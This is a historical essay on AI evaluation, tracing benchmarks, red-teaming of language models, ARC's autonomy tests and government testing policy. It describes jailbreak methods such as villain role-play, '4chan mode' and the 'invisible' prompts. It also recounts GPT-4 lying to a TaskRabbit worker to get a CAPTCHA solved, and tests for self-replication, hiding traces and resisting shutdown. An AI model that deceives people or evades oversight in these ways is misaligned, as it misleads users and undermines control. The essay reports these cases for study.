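Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania who had worked at Bell Labs, later popularised the name "common task framework" for the arrangement. *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) lists among its conventions a defined prediction task, publicly available data and a held-out test set. Every team builds a system from examples that the organiser publishes with the right answers. The organiser keeps back further examples, whose answers the teams never see. A referee runs the systems on these or collects their output. A program then calculates the scores, and the organiser ranks the teams.

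Liberman found that over decades of these contests, error rates fell by a roughly constant percentage each year until they reached a floor that depended on the task and the quality of the data. If the error rate fell by one-fifth a year, for example, it would drop from 30% to below 10% in five years. He also found that most of the progress came from small steps, and that a gain of one percentage point could be cause for celebration.

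Funders liked this because they no longer had to rely on researchers' accounts of their own progress. But Orr and Kang quote a sceptical remark that circulated in government agencies, "You can not turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure", and a researcher who felt he was "in first grade again". Still, some laboratories joined the contests without DARPA money, and researchers began to score their systems on spare test data every hour. In 1992 DARPA and NIST started the Text Retrieval Conference, a yearly series of contests in searching documents. NIST later quoted Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, crediting the conference with improving information retrieval.

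NIST called these exercises evaluations. *The 1997 Hub-5NE Evaluation Plan* (NIST, 1997) invited any interested site to transcribe telephone speech in Arabic, German, Mandarin and Spanish. NIST was to send out the data on 29 August, receive results by 19 September and hold a workshop in November.

NIST's *OpenASR21 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2021) shows how strict the rules became. It covers speech recognition in 15 languages for which few recordings exist. For each language, NIST supplied ten hours of speech for training, ten for development and five for the test. Teams could study the training recordings and tune their systems on the development set, but they could not examine the test recordings, even afterwards, because NIST might use them again. During the one-week test, a team could submit results for a language up to five times under each set of training rules, and learned only its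 overall score each time. Each team also had to describe its system in at least five pages, which NIST published.

The contest resembled a financial audit in some ways. NIST entered no system of its own and announced its scoring rules in advance. But it set no error rate above which a system failed, and no professional body supervised or licensed the people who ran the test. NIST also tried to stop anyone from treating the results as an official verdict. Teams could publish their own scores but not advertise their rank, and they needed written consent to compare themselves publicly with other teams. They could not suggest that NIST endorsed their product, and NIST said that its own reports on the contest should not be treated as official findings of the US government. An auditor signs a conclusion so that other people can act on it, whereas NIST published a measurement and disclaimed the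 conclusions a buyer might want to draw from it.

### From referees to leaderboards

Government agencies gradually lost their central role. *Benchmarking* (Church, Liberman and Kordoni, 2021) contrasts the earlier leadership from above with a later period in which researchers proposed tests and others adopted them. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how David Aha, a graduate student, had set up an online repository of machine learning datasets. In the early 1990s, researchers at Bell Labs reworked one of NIST's collections of handwritten digits into MNIST, which became one of the best-known benchmarks in the field.

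Although statisticians had long advised keeping test data secret, machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet, according to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an account from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Researchers could download a test and its answers, score their own systems and report the results in a paper, usually in a table with the best figure in bold. This made research much faster, but it also meant that nobody independent did the scoring. Readers had to trust that researchers had not tuned their systems to the test, and most papers gave them no way to check.

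Some organisers still held back their test data. In 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, offered $1 million to whoever could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own program. It released 100 million ratings by about 480,000 customers and kept a private test set. Orr and Kang report that more than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part, and that some kept refreshing the leaderboard in the final hours. A team that included AT&T researchers won in 2009.

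Netflix's 10% threshold was a kind of pass mark, but it only determined who won the money. The company never used the winning program, which combined 104 algorithms and would have taken too much engineering to run. Netflix had also begun streaming films during the contest, so it could see what people watched, and predicting their star ratings mattered less. The winner's score was correct and met the stated criterion, but that criterion no longer matched what Netflix needed.

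ImageNet, a collection of photographs labeled with the objects in them, had a greater effect on AI research. Between 2010 and 2017 its makers ran a yearly contest with about 1.3 million of these images. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat all rivals by more than ten percentage points. Its design resembled that of a 1989 network, but training on graphics cards let its makers use 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000. Many researchers had regarded neural networks as a dead end. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says their minds began to change only after striking results on a benchmark that everyone understood.

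### GLUE, BIG-bench and "evals"

Language researchers built similar contests. GLUE, released in 2018, combined nine tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or whether a film review is positive, into a single average. It kept the test answers private and scored submitted systems. Within little more than a year, the best systems scored higher than the human volunteers used for comparison. In 2019 largely the same group released SuperGLUE, a harder set of tasks, and systems passed its human score in early 2021. That year Google began collecting tasks for BIG-bench, partly to create a test that models would not outgrow so quickly. It grew to more than 200 tasks from several hundred researchers.

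In all three cases the makers compared models with people, but the human score was not a criterion, because a system can match paid volunteers at classifying film reviews without being safe or fit for any particular job. When models passed the human score, the makers wrote a harder test. An auditor whose client met the standard would issue an opinion and would not normally raise the standard.

By 2018 the word "evaluation" was in the name of the field's favourite test, GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). Nobody seems to have recorded when people who trained language models began to shorten it to "evals". Speech researchers may have passed on the short form with the method, since NIST's plan for 2021 calls its three sets of recordings "Build", "Dev" and "Eval". Or people who used the word many times a day may have shortened it themselves. Either way, the slang came from a setting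 in which a model's developers tested it repeatedly to find out whether their latest change had helped. An eval used this way is more like a measurement than an inspection, so it is not odd for developers to run it themselves.

### What the scores left out

Koch and Peterson argue that this efficiency harmed the field as a whole. In most sciences, researchers judge a new idea by several values, including accuracy, simplicity and how much it explains. A benchmark measures only accuracy on one task. Machine learning papers in the 1980s and 1990s often included a "learning curve", a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed how efficiently a method used data. Tables of final accuracy later largely replaced these graphs. When a paper needed a record score to get into a leading conference, the safest plan was to make a small improvement to the current best method.

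Koch and Peterson support this with a count of about 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018. Publications on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while output from other approaches stayed flat, which Koch and Peterson regard as a decline because the field was growing fast. They call the result a "monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, repeats the argument and adds other problems that Koch attributes to the same habits, including privacy violations, harm to underpaid data workers and heavy energy use.

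The count shows that the field narrowed, but it doesn't show that benchmarks were the reason. As Koch and Peterson say, graphics cards and large datasets helped neural networks more than other methods, and technology companies had plenty of both. If neural networks were better at most tasks, researchers would probably have moved to them however methods were judged, though perhaps more slowly. The disappearance of the learning curve is better evidence for Koch and Peterson's case, because it shows that researchers stopped reporting a quality they had once cared about.

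Orr and Kang liken the culture to sport. Standard court lines make a basketball game in Toronto comparable with one in New Orleans, just as a shared dataset makes results comparable across laboratories, and players in both come to care about the rules of the game above all. They also found that datasets often became standards by accident. A team picks a dataset because it is convenient, its paper becomes famous, and anyone who wants to claim an improvement then has to use the same data. Highleyman had called his cards a temporary standard, but his caveats faded as others adopted the cards. Orr and Kang chose three episodes to illustrate a trend and do not claim to cover the whole history.

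Researchers call the best score to date the "state of the art". Campolo sees in this phrase a "presentist" outlook, in which people choose what to work on next based on the latest record.

The most direct challenge to the tests themselves was *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021). Raji had also audited facial analysis software and helped to design Google's internal audits. The paper criticised the habit of treating a few popular benchmarks, including ImageNet and GLUE, as measures of progress towards general ability. This is a problem of construct validity, which means whether a test measures what it claims to. GLUE's nine language tasks, chosen because data was available, are not a sample of everything people do with language, because there is no list of such things to sample from. A rise from 80 to 90 on GLUE therefore shows that a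 system has become better at those tasks, but further argument is needed to show that it understands language better in general.

Benchmarks have met the same objection in other sciences. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the theory of validity, which psychologists developed for exams and personality tests, to machine learning. One of its examples is the question of whether people's lives are unpredictable. If hundreds of teams compete to predict which children will finish school and all of them do badly, the low scores could mean that chance plays a large part in children's lives, that the organisers failed to collect the facts that matter, or that the teams used poor methods. A benchmark can establish which entry predicted best, which is what its inventors wanted it for, but further claims need separate evidence.

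### Tuning to the test

Statisticians also worried that repeated use of a shared test could make the best scores misleading. As an invented example, suppose that a thousand research groups each submit a system that is right 90% of the time, and that the test has 10,000 questions. Each score will differ from 90% by luck, typically by about 0.3 percentage points. The luckiest system will score about 91%, and its makers will announce a gain of one point, although no system is better than any other. NIST's limit of five submissions helped guard against this. Popular public benchmarks had no such limit, and researchers evaluated systems on them thousands of times.

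*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* finds that ImageNet reliably supported improvements in models for nearly a decade, despite intense competition that, by this reasoning, should have produced a list of lucky winners. Benchmarks broke the statisticians' rules and worked anyway, and the same source calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". This is a strong defence of rankings, but not of exact scores, which can all be too high while the order of the systems stays right. The correct order is enough for a researcher choosing between two methods, but an auditor comparing a score with a fixed threshold needs the score itself to be right.

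Max Welling, another contributor to *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, called solid benchmarking the key to progress and to "keeping us honest", although he wanted better metrics than academics tend to use. History also supports the defenders of benchmarks. Highleyman had exposed a large gap between claim and performance with little more than some punch cards, and DARPA's contests took only two years to settle an argument about rules and statistics that researchers had failed to settle by debate. These tests needed no licensed examiner, because rivals with the same data could repeat them and had good reason to.

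That safeguard weakened once developers trained language models on text from the internet, which also contains many test questions. Orr and Kang note that one widely used collection of training text included examples from GLUE's test. Developers who used it may have trained their models on some of the test questions, even if nobody meant to cheat. Outsiders could discover this because the collection was public. When a company keeps its training data secret, a rival can still run the same test on the finished model, but cannot find out whether the training data included the questions.

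## How AI developers and safety researchers settled on evals and red-teaming, 2019 to 2023

A benchmark can catch only the failures its makers thought to test for. A chatbot that answers anything users type can also fail in ways nobody has listed, so developers of language models began asking people to search for failures. They took the method and its name, red-teaming, from the military and computer security.

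### From war games to chatbots

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces represented Prussia's forces and red pieces the enemy's. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s.

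The National Security Agency brought red-teaming to computer security in the 1980s, when its red teams began testing classified systems for weaknesses. In June 1997 the agency acted as the enemy in Eligible Receiver 97, a Defense Department exercise that included mock cyberattacks. After the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq, the Army taught officers at Fort Leavenworth to question their own side's assumptions, which gave red-teaming a broader meaning.

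A red team usually belongs to the organisation it attacks. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, describe the military version as assigning members of one's own forces to act as the enemy. A company that says it red-teamed a model is therefore not claiming that anyone independent examined it. Majumdar and colleagues write that an organisation need not address every risk its red team identifies, whereas an auditor who finds a breach of the audit criteria must report it. They also complain that AI companies mostly use red teams to attack finished models, although the method was meant to challenge a plan before anyone had committed to it.

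*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was an early proposal to extend red-teaming to AI. It left open what lessons past red-team exercises offered, and whether attacking AI systems took the same skills as building them.

### Two proposals from 2020

In April 2019 a group of researchers held a workshop on how AI developers could back up their claims about their systems. The report that followed, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), recommended both third-party auditing and red-team exercises. It defined auditing as a structured process that assesses whether an organisation's behaviour is consistent with relevant principles, regulations or norms. An outside auditor could examine trade secrets and personal data that the developer could not publish, then tell everyone else whether the developer's claims were accurate. This is close to what accountants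 mean by auditing, and the report cited finance and air travel as industries where it had worked.

They also noted that nobody had established techniques or best practices for auditing AI systems. Licensing auditors might not be feasible, given how many methods and applications the field covered, and audits would need funding. They therefore recommended that a coalition of stakeholders create a task force to research ways to conduct and fund audits.

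Best practices for red-teaming AI were also at an early stage, but the recommendation was only that developers run the exercises and share their tools. A growing number of companies already had red teams. A developer could follow this advice with its own staff, while an audit required a standard and a body of auditors that did not exist. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) repeated the call for outside auditors with access to restricted information, and over the next two years developers published red-teaming results. The difference in what audits and red-teaming required probably explains much of this outcome.

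### Machines and crowds as attackers

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company DeepMind, describes using one language model to write test questions for another, because people can write only so many by hand. The paper starts from the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down after hostile users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers on Twitter. Microsoft admitted "a critical oversight".

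The researchers gave the attacking model the opening of a list, "List of questions to ask someone", and let it continue until they had half a million questions. A chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) answered them, and a separate program, which the researchers had trained to recognise offensive text, flagged 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7%. The researchers then rewarded the attacking model for questions that drew offensive answers. One version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but its questions were repetitive, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

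Both percentages describe the same chatbot, so a failure rate from red-teaming depends on the attacker as well as the target, and nobody can compare it with a pass mark that doesn't specify the attacker. The rate also depends on the program that judges the answers. If, hypothetically, that program wrongly flagged one in a hundred harmless answers, nearly 5,000 of the 18,444 failures would be false alarms. Perez and colleagues acknowledged that such programs are often inaccurate or biased and could miss real failures. They presented their method as a complement to testing by people.

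Anthropic recruited 324 American crowdworkers, most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and asked them to "make the AI behave badly" (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). The workers made 38,961 attacks, each a conversation on a topic of their choice. At every turn they picked the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. Anthropic used the choices to train less harmful models as well as to measure the existing ones. This was an efficient use of data for engineering, but an accountant who had helped to write the figures under examination would not be independent enough to audit them.

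The attacks covered models of three sizes and four types. Models trained with human feedback, which rewarded the answers people preferred, became harder to attack as they grew larger. For the other types, size made no clear difference. Systems that generated 16 answers to each message and showed only the two least harmful were the hardest to attack, although they often stayed harmless by dodging the question. Showing a model sample conversations in which an assistant was helpful, honest and harmless did little against the attackers. The same technique had looked effective in Anthropic's earlier work, which used a fixed set of test prompts, so the two ways of testing gave different results for the same safeguard.

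The study is unusually open about how little the attackers and reviewers agreed on. Anthropic let the workers decide what counted as "harmful." When three other people reviewed a sample of 1,000 attacks, their agreement on how successful each had been was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. If each rater called half the attacks successful, 0.49 would mean that any two agreed on about three-quarters of them, compared with half by chance.

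Coverage was also uneven. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Nobody asked for malicious computer code, although the models had been trained partly on code. Anthropic's own staff could get harmful answers by asking a model to play a villain, for example by entering "4chan mode", named after an abusive web forum. The published data contained no attacks of this type.

Ganguli and colleagues had designed their red-teaming process in isolation, and they published their instructions hoping the field would develop shared norms. They wanted a wider community to settle questions such as who should red-team and what counts as a successful attack. They warned that most organisations have strong reasons to keep such findings private, because the findings can be embarrassing. They also could not tell whether workers who asked the model for bomb-making instructions knew enough to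 judge the answers, and suggested bringing in outside organisations with the right expertise.

### Fifty experts and a disclaimer

OpenAI had already used domain experts to probe DALL·E 2, its image generator. In August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI began recruiting outsiders to test the new language model. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document OpenAI published with the model's release in March 2023, reports that more than 50 experts took part, from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and education.

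The testers worked on early versions of GPT-4 and on versions with unfinished safeguards. One tester connected the model to chemistry and web-search tools, and the combination found purchasable chemicals similar to a leukaemia drug. The supplier asked for a university address, but the compound arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI did not know whether the supplier had recognised the buyer as a university researcher or had made a mistake. Other experts tested whether GPT-4 could help plan attacks or write phishing e-mails, and OpenAI used their findings to train the model to refuse more requests.

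OpenAI chose the experts and acknowledged that its choices favoured people with ties to English-speaking Western countries and risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. It thanked them by name as "expert adversarial testers and red teamers" and said that taking part was "not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI" or of its policies. Unlike auditors, these testers put their names to the process but not to any conclusion, which protected both them and OpenAI's readers.

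OpenAI thought even the term "red-teaming" implied too much. In a footnote, the company said it used the term "informally", for stress tests and searches for unusual failures as well as for simulated attacks. It was working on clearer terminology, partly to avoid "false assurances", and cited advice from Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security firm Trail of Bits.

### Could GPT-4 copy itself?

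ARC Evals, a group of outside testers, wanted to know whether a model could survive and spread without human help. The team was part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems acting as people intend, and later became a separate organisation named METR, for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. METR explained on an early version of its website that AI systems might one day pursue goals at odds with a thriving civilisation, and that if they could also copy themselves and resist shutdown, it would be hard to put an upper limit on the damage.

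For GPT-4, the team asked whether the model, running on a rented server with a small amount of money and an account with a language-model service, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and become harder to stop. Because GPT-4 only produces text, the researchers connected it to a simple program that carried out the commands it wrote and returned the results. The model could reason step by step before each command and delegate work to copies of itself. They then tested it on parts of the problem, such as running a phishing attack on a particular person, setting up another language model on a new server, hiding its traces and hiring people online.

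In one episode that became famous, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people do odd jobs, to have them solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had prompted the model to reason aloud, and it reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

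ARC found the early versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own, and OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of doing so. However, OpenAI did not let ARC fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on the task, which might have improved its performance. ARC also did not have the version that OpenAI released, whose longer memory for text and better performance on some problems could have helped with the task. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reach "a reliable judgement" about these abilities.

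OpenAI released GPT-4 before ARC had tested the final version. An accountant who could not examine a company's final accounts would have to qualify the opinion or decline to give one, and a buyer or lender would notice. ARC gave no such opinion. It reported an experiment and its conditions, as researchers do, and OpenAI alone decided whether to release the model.

The team also tested Anthropic's Claude in early 2023, before its wider release. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) published a fuller account that August in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They tested four agents, programs that combine a language model with tools for acting in the world, on twelve tasks related to replication. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, but the researchers concluded that their tests could not rule out that models of the near future would be able to replicate.

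### Evaluations for extreme risks

In May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) set out a general plan for this kind of testing. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC. The paper focused on harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Existing tests measured such things as bias, toxicity and truthfulness, and very few addressed harm on that scale.

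"Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" (2023) proposed measuring a model's abilities separately from its inclinations. Dangerous capability evaluations would show whether a model could do things such as break into computer systems, manipulate people, help someone acquire weapons or spread copies of itself. Alignment evaluations would show whether it tended to use such abilities harmfully, for instance by resisting shutdown or pursuing goals its users had not given it. The paper's rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued the wrong goals. Under this rule, such a model counts as highly dangerous even if it behaves well in ordinary use, and its developer has to show that its controls are strong enough.

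The results were to inform decisions at several points. Before a large training run, the developer would test smaller or earlier models for warning signs, and would delay or pause the run if the results were worrying enough. Before release, it would use the results in a risk assessment to decide whether to release the model and with what restrictions. After release, it would keep testing as users found new uses and the company updated the model. It would also match its security to the abilities it had found and report results to outsiders.

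Shevlane and colleagues used both "evaluation" and "audit". They wanted evidence from the developer's own tests, from outside researchers with access to the model, and from an "external model audit", meaning an evaluation by an independent auditor that served as, or contributed to, a judgement about whether the developer should train or release a model. They suggested that in a mature system an outside auditor or regulator might have to approve a risky training run, and they asked governments to require audits of both models and developers' risk assessments. They conceded that the ecosystem for outside evaluations and audits was "currently under-developed".

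Shevlane and colleagues supported their idea of an external audit by citing work by Raji, whose audits of facial analysis software appear earlier in this history, and the tests by ARC Evals. ARC's test of GPT-4 thus had three names within a few months. OpenAI had given ARC access as part of its "expert red teaming" and called the result a "preliminary model evaluation", and Shevlane and colleagues cited it under auditing. The test met very little of the professional definition of an audit. ARC was a separate organisation, but it had no published standard to judge GPT-4 against and issued no conclusion that others could act on.

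Shevlane and colleagues described a hazard that auditors of hiring software or search engines rarely face. Publishing the results of a bias audit puts pressure on a company to improve, but publishing a test of whether a model can help build a weapon could show others that it is possible, and the questions could be used to train a more dangerous model. Their plan therefore had to balance openness against secrecy. They also worried that developers would train models to pass the tests, as Volkswagen had designed cars to pass emissions tests, and suggested that auditors keep some tests private.

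### Safety researchers who did speak of audits

AI developers and safety researchers could have used the word "audit". The Institute of Internal Auditors had published a framework for auditing AI in 2017 and 2018. In 2023 Mökander and colleagues distinguished audits of a company's governance, of its models and of the applications built on them, a scheme that both Schuett and "Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" cited. Under that scheme, ARC's work could count as a model audit, and other examiners could address other questions.

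Schuett's own proposal, the internal audit team described earlier, concerned governance. He recommended an arrangement that most listed companies use in some form. The teams that make a product manage its risks, specialists such as compliance staff advise and challenge them, and internal auditors tell the board whether the arrangement works. At an AI company, the auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett warned that internal audit adds friction and that senior managers can capture it.

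This kind of audit did not depend on progress in testing models. An auditor can check from documents whether a company ran its promised tests before a release, recorded the results and told its board, without knowing how much biological knowledge makes a model dangerous. But a company can follow its procedures perfectly and still release a dangerous model if the tests are poor. People who feared a catastrophe cared most about the tests, so it is not surprising that they focused on them.

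In *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, the safety organisation Apollo Research described itself as an external AI auditor, though it planned to test models for dangerous abilities and deception, much as ARC did. It divided audits into five categories: evaluations of AI systems, and reviews of how companies train models, how they release them, how they secure them, and how the institutions around them work. Apollo thus treated evaluation as a part of auditing rather than an alternative to it. It also thought auditors could help write standards, and warned that audits might create false confidence or help companies look safer than they were.

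### Why most testers avoided the word

Almost no one at the time argued for "evaluation" over "audit", so the reasons must be inferred mostly from the obstacles people described. The closest to a direct statement is Schuett's remark that METR sees itself as "a research organization that seeks to advance the science of model evaluations". An organisation still developing its methods has good reason not to call itself an auditor, because the title implies that the methods are settled.

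There were no agreed criteria for when a developer had to hold a model back. American employment law gave auditors of hiring software a four-fifths rule, but no comparable threshold existed for a model's ability to write phishing emails. "Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" called for delay after "sufficiently concerning" results but did not specify which results would qualify. Ganguli's reviewers had struggled to agree even on whether a single attack had worked.

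The methods were also too new for testers to conclude with confidence that a model lacked a dangerous capability. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had existed for many months before researchers discovered that asking it to reason in steps made it much more capable. A tester who had found nothing dangerous before then would have reported honestly and still been wrong about what the model could do. In 2023 no evaluator could have offered reasonable assurance against that kind of mistake.

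Testing a model before release also requires the developer's permission, unlike auditing a service already on sale. OpenAI decided which versions ARC saw and what ARC could do with them. No law required OpenAI to give anyone access, and a tester who published a harsh verdict had no guarantee of being invited to test the next model. There is no evidence that this softened ARC's report, which clearly described its own limits. Still, a tester whose access depends on the developer's goodwill is badly placed to act as a judge. Apollo therefore argued that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them.

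These obstacles would shrink if governments wrote standards and gave testers a right of access, but "evaluation" would still be the more accurate word for ARC's work. ARC asked whether GPT-4 could copy itself to a new server. That question is not about compliance, and it has an answer even if no rule forbids copying. Researchers who expected new abilities to appear without warning wanted that answer before anyone had thought of a rule. The term "evaluation" becomes inadequate only when someone has to use the answer to decide whether to release the model.

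Companies had their own reasons to like the softer terms. Gillespie and colleagues observe that red-teaming quickly became a normal step in releasing a model after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, even though its meaning stayed vague, and that developers presented it as proof of public responsibility. In August 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers attacked the leading chatbots at DEF CON, a hackers' conference. A company can advertise that experts or hackers have red-teamed its product without anyone having to state whether the product is safe. It is less clear that companies chose the term for that reason, since the people who introduced it had taken it from computer security for practical purposes.

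### Thresholds the companies wrote themselves

Late in 2023 the developers began to supply the missing criteria. In September, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. The company promised to hold back training or release if its safeguards did not match the level a model had reached. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which graded models' risk from low to critical in four areas, including cybersecurity and biological threats. It promised to release only models that scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place.

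Under these policies a test result had a consequence, as with the 75% threshold in the invented biology test at the start of this history. That brought evals closer to audits, because an outsider could in principle compare the company's actions with its promises. In 2023, however, the company usually wrote the threshold, ran the test and decided whether the result had crossed it. Accountants require criteria to be neutral and complete, and a company that stands to lose a product launch is poorly placed to write neutral ones. In the companies' defence, nobody else had offered any criteria, and a published threshold gave critics something specific to dispute.

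Evaluations did not always give a model a clear grade. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Participants were randomly assigned to work on tasks related to making a biological threat, using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI called the evaluation a possible "tripwire" that would signal a need for caution and further testing. This was a modest and sensible use of a noisy experiment, but it did not yet set a criterion that a model could fail.

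Both companies have since rewritten their policies. OpenAI's 2025 revision reduced the grades to "High" and "Critical" and dropped persuasion from its tracked areas. Anthropic's February 2026 version no longer included the original promise to pause unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell behind. The companies still set their own thresholds in 2026, so an auditor checking a developer against its policy must first establish which version applied at release.

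## How governments took over the language of testing, 2023 to 2025

In late October 2023, the European Union and the United States both made rules for checking powerful algorithms, but used different words for the checks. On 20 October the European Commission (2023) adopted detailed rules for independent audits of the largest online platforms, such as Facebook and YouTube. It called these audits "an important tool" for supervising whether platforms obey the law. Ten days later President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to give the US government the results of their "AI red-team testing". That same week, at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the British government promised "evaluations" of new models.

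Lawmakers evidently knew how to require an audit, but for frontier AI they adopted the vocabulary of developers and safety researchers, along with their habit of testing without a pass mark.

### The founding texts

The first American text was the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a set of voluntary commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, accepted that July. The companies promised "internal and external red-teaming" of new models, with help from independent experts. The red teams were to test whether a model was biased, could help with biological or chemical weapons, could hack, could control physical systems or could copy itself. ARC had tested GPT-4 for self-copying only months before.

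The promise covered only models more powerful than any already on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies called red-teaming and other evaluations "an open area of scientific inquiry" and said they would publish results on dangerous capabilities only where they thought this responsible. The word "audit" does not appear in the commitments, but journalists used it immediately. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), an Associated Press report, noted that some commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

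Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort" to find an AI system's weaknesses, often carried out with the developer. Almost any organised search for faults would count. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI hacking in the White House's Executive Order* points out that this definition was broader than the usual one in computer security, because the tester did not have to imitate an attacker.

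Biden made reporting compulsory under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to report their red-team results and what they had done to improve on them, but the reporting rule did not forbid them to release a model that had done badly. Biden also told NIST to start work on guidance for "evaluating and auditing AI capabilities", but his order defined neither term. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

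The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a menu of voluntary practices for developers, five days before the Bletchley summit. In it, outsiders would evaluate and red-team a model but "audit" its training data. The difference makes some sense, because an examiner can search a dataset for material that should not be there, while nobody had a comparable list of things that a finished model must not be able to do. The government also mentioned "independent audits" as one way to check that a company followed its own safety policy, and called the market for third-party audits "currently nascent".

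The same menu came close to asking for audit criteria. It advised developers to set risk thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. But the government doubted that anyone could yet define tests that would reliably detect all the risks, and it suggested that developers also consider forecasts and unexpected findings.

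At the summit, 28 countries, including China, and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which gives developers of the most powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, to be met through "safety testing" and "evaluations". On the second day, a smaller group without China accepted in *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023) that governments had a growing role in seeing that "external evaluations" took place. Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute and explained its purpose in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023).

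| Document | Word used | Who does the work | Criteria | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | "internal and external red-teaming" | Developer, with outside experts | None | Developer reports it, where responsible |
| White House order 14110, October 2023 | "AI red-teaming" | Developer | Guidance that NIST had yet to write | Developer tells the government, and describes its remedies |
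| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "safety testing", "evaluations" | Mainly developers | None | Not specified |
| Safety Testing statement, November 2023 | "external evaluations" | Outsiders; governments see that it happens | International standards "where possible" | Governments may share it with other countries |
| UK institute's founding document, November 2023 | "evaluations" | The institute and its partners | None; not "a pass/fail test" | Institute informs; developer decides |

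Like Shevlane and colleagues in their May 2023 paper on extreme risks, the British government distinguished what a model can do from what it tends to do, and it included deception and self-replication among the things to test. The British institute could test a model before release only if the company gave it access, which companies had only pledged to do. The government therefore had little reason to use "audit", a word that implies a right of inspection.

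### What the British institute said it was not

The UK prime minister's office announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the institute would help ensure that developers were not "marking their own homework". According to its founding document, the institute was needed because most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, and nobody outside could verify the results.

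The institute's evaluations would improve understanding of a system's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards, and warn governments early of the worst risks. The UK government described the institute as "not a regulator". It would not grade systems, designate any of them "safe" or take responsibility for decisions to release them, and its evaluations would not set conditions for release.

The stated reason was scientific. Evaluations might fail to find the limits of what a model could do, or to show that its safeguards worked. About a year later, the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* still called the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification, meaning confident assurance that a particular system is safe. Accountants have a similar rule and must refuse an assurance job if no suitable criteria exist. The reason was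 probably also political, since a government that had called a chatbot safe would share the blame when someone misused it.

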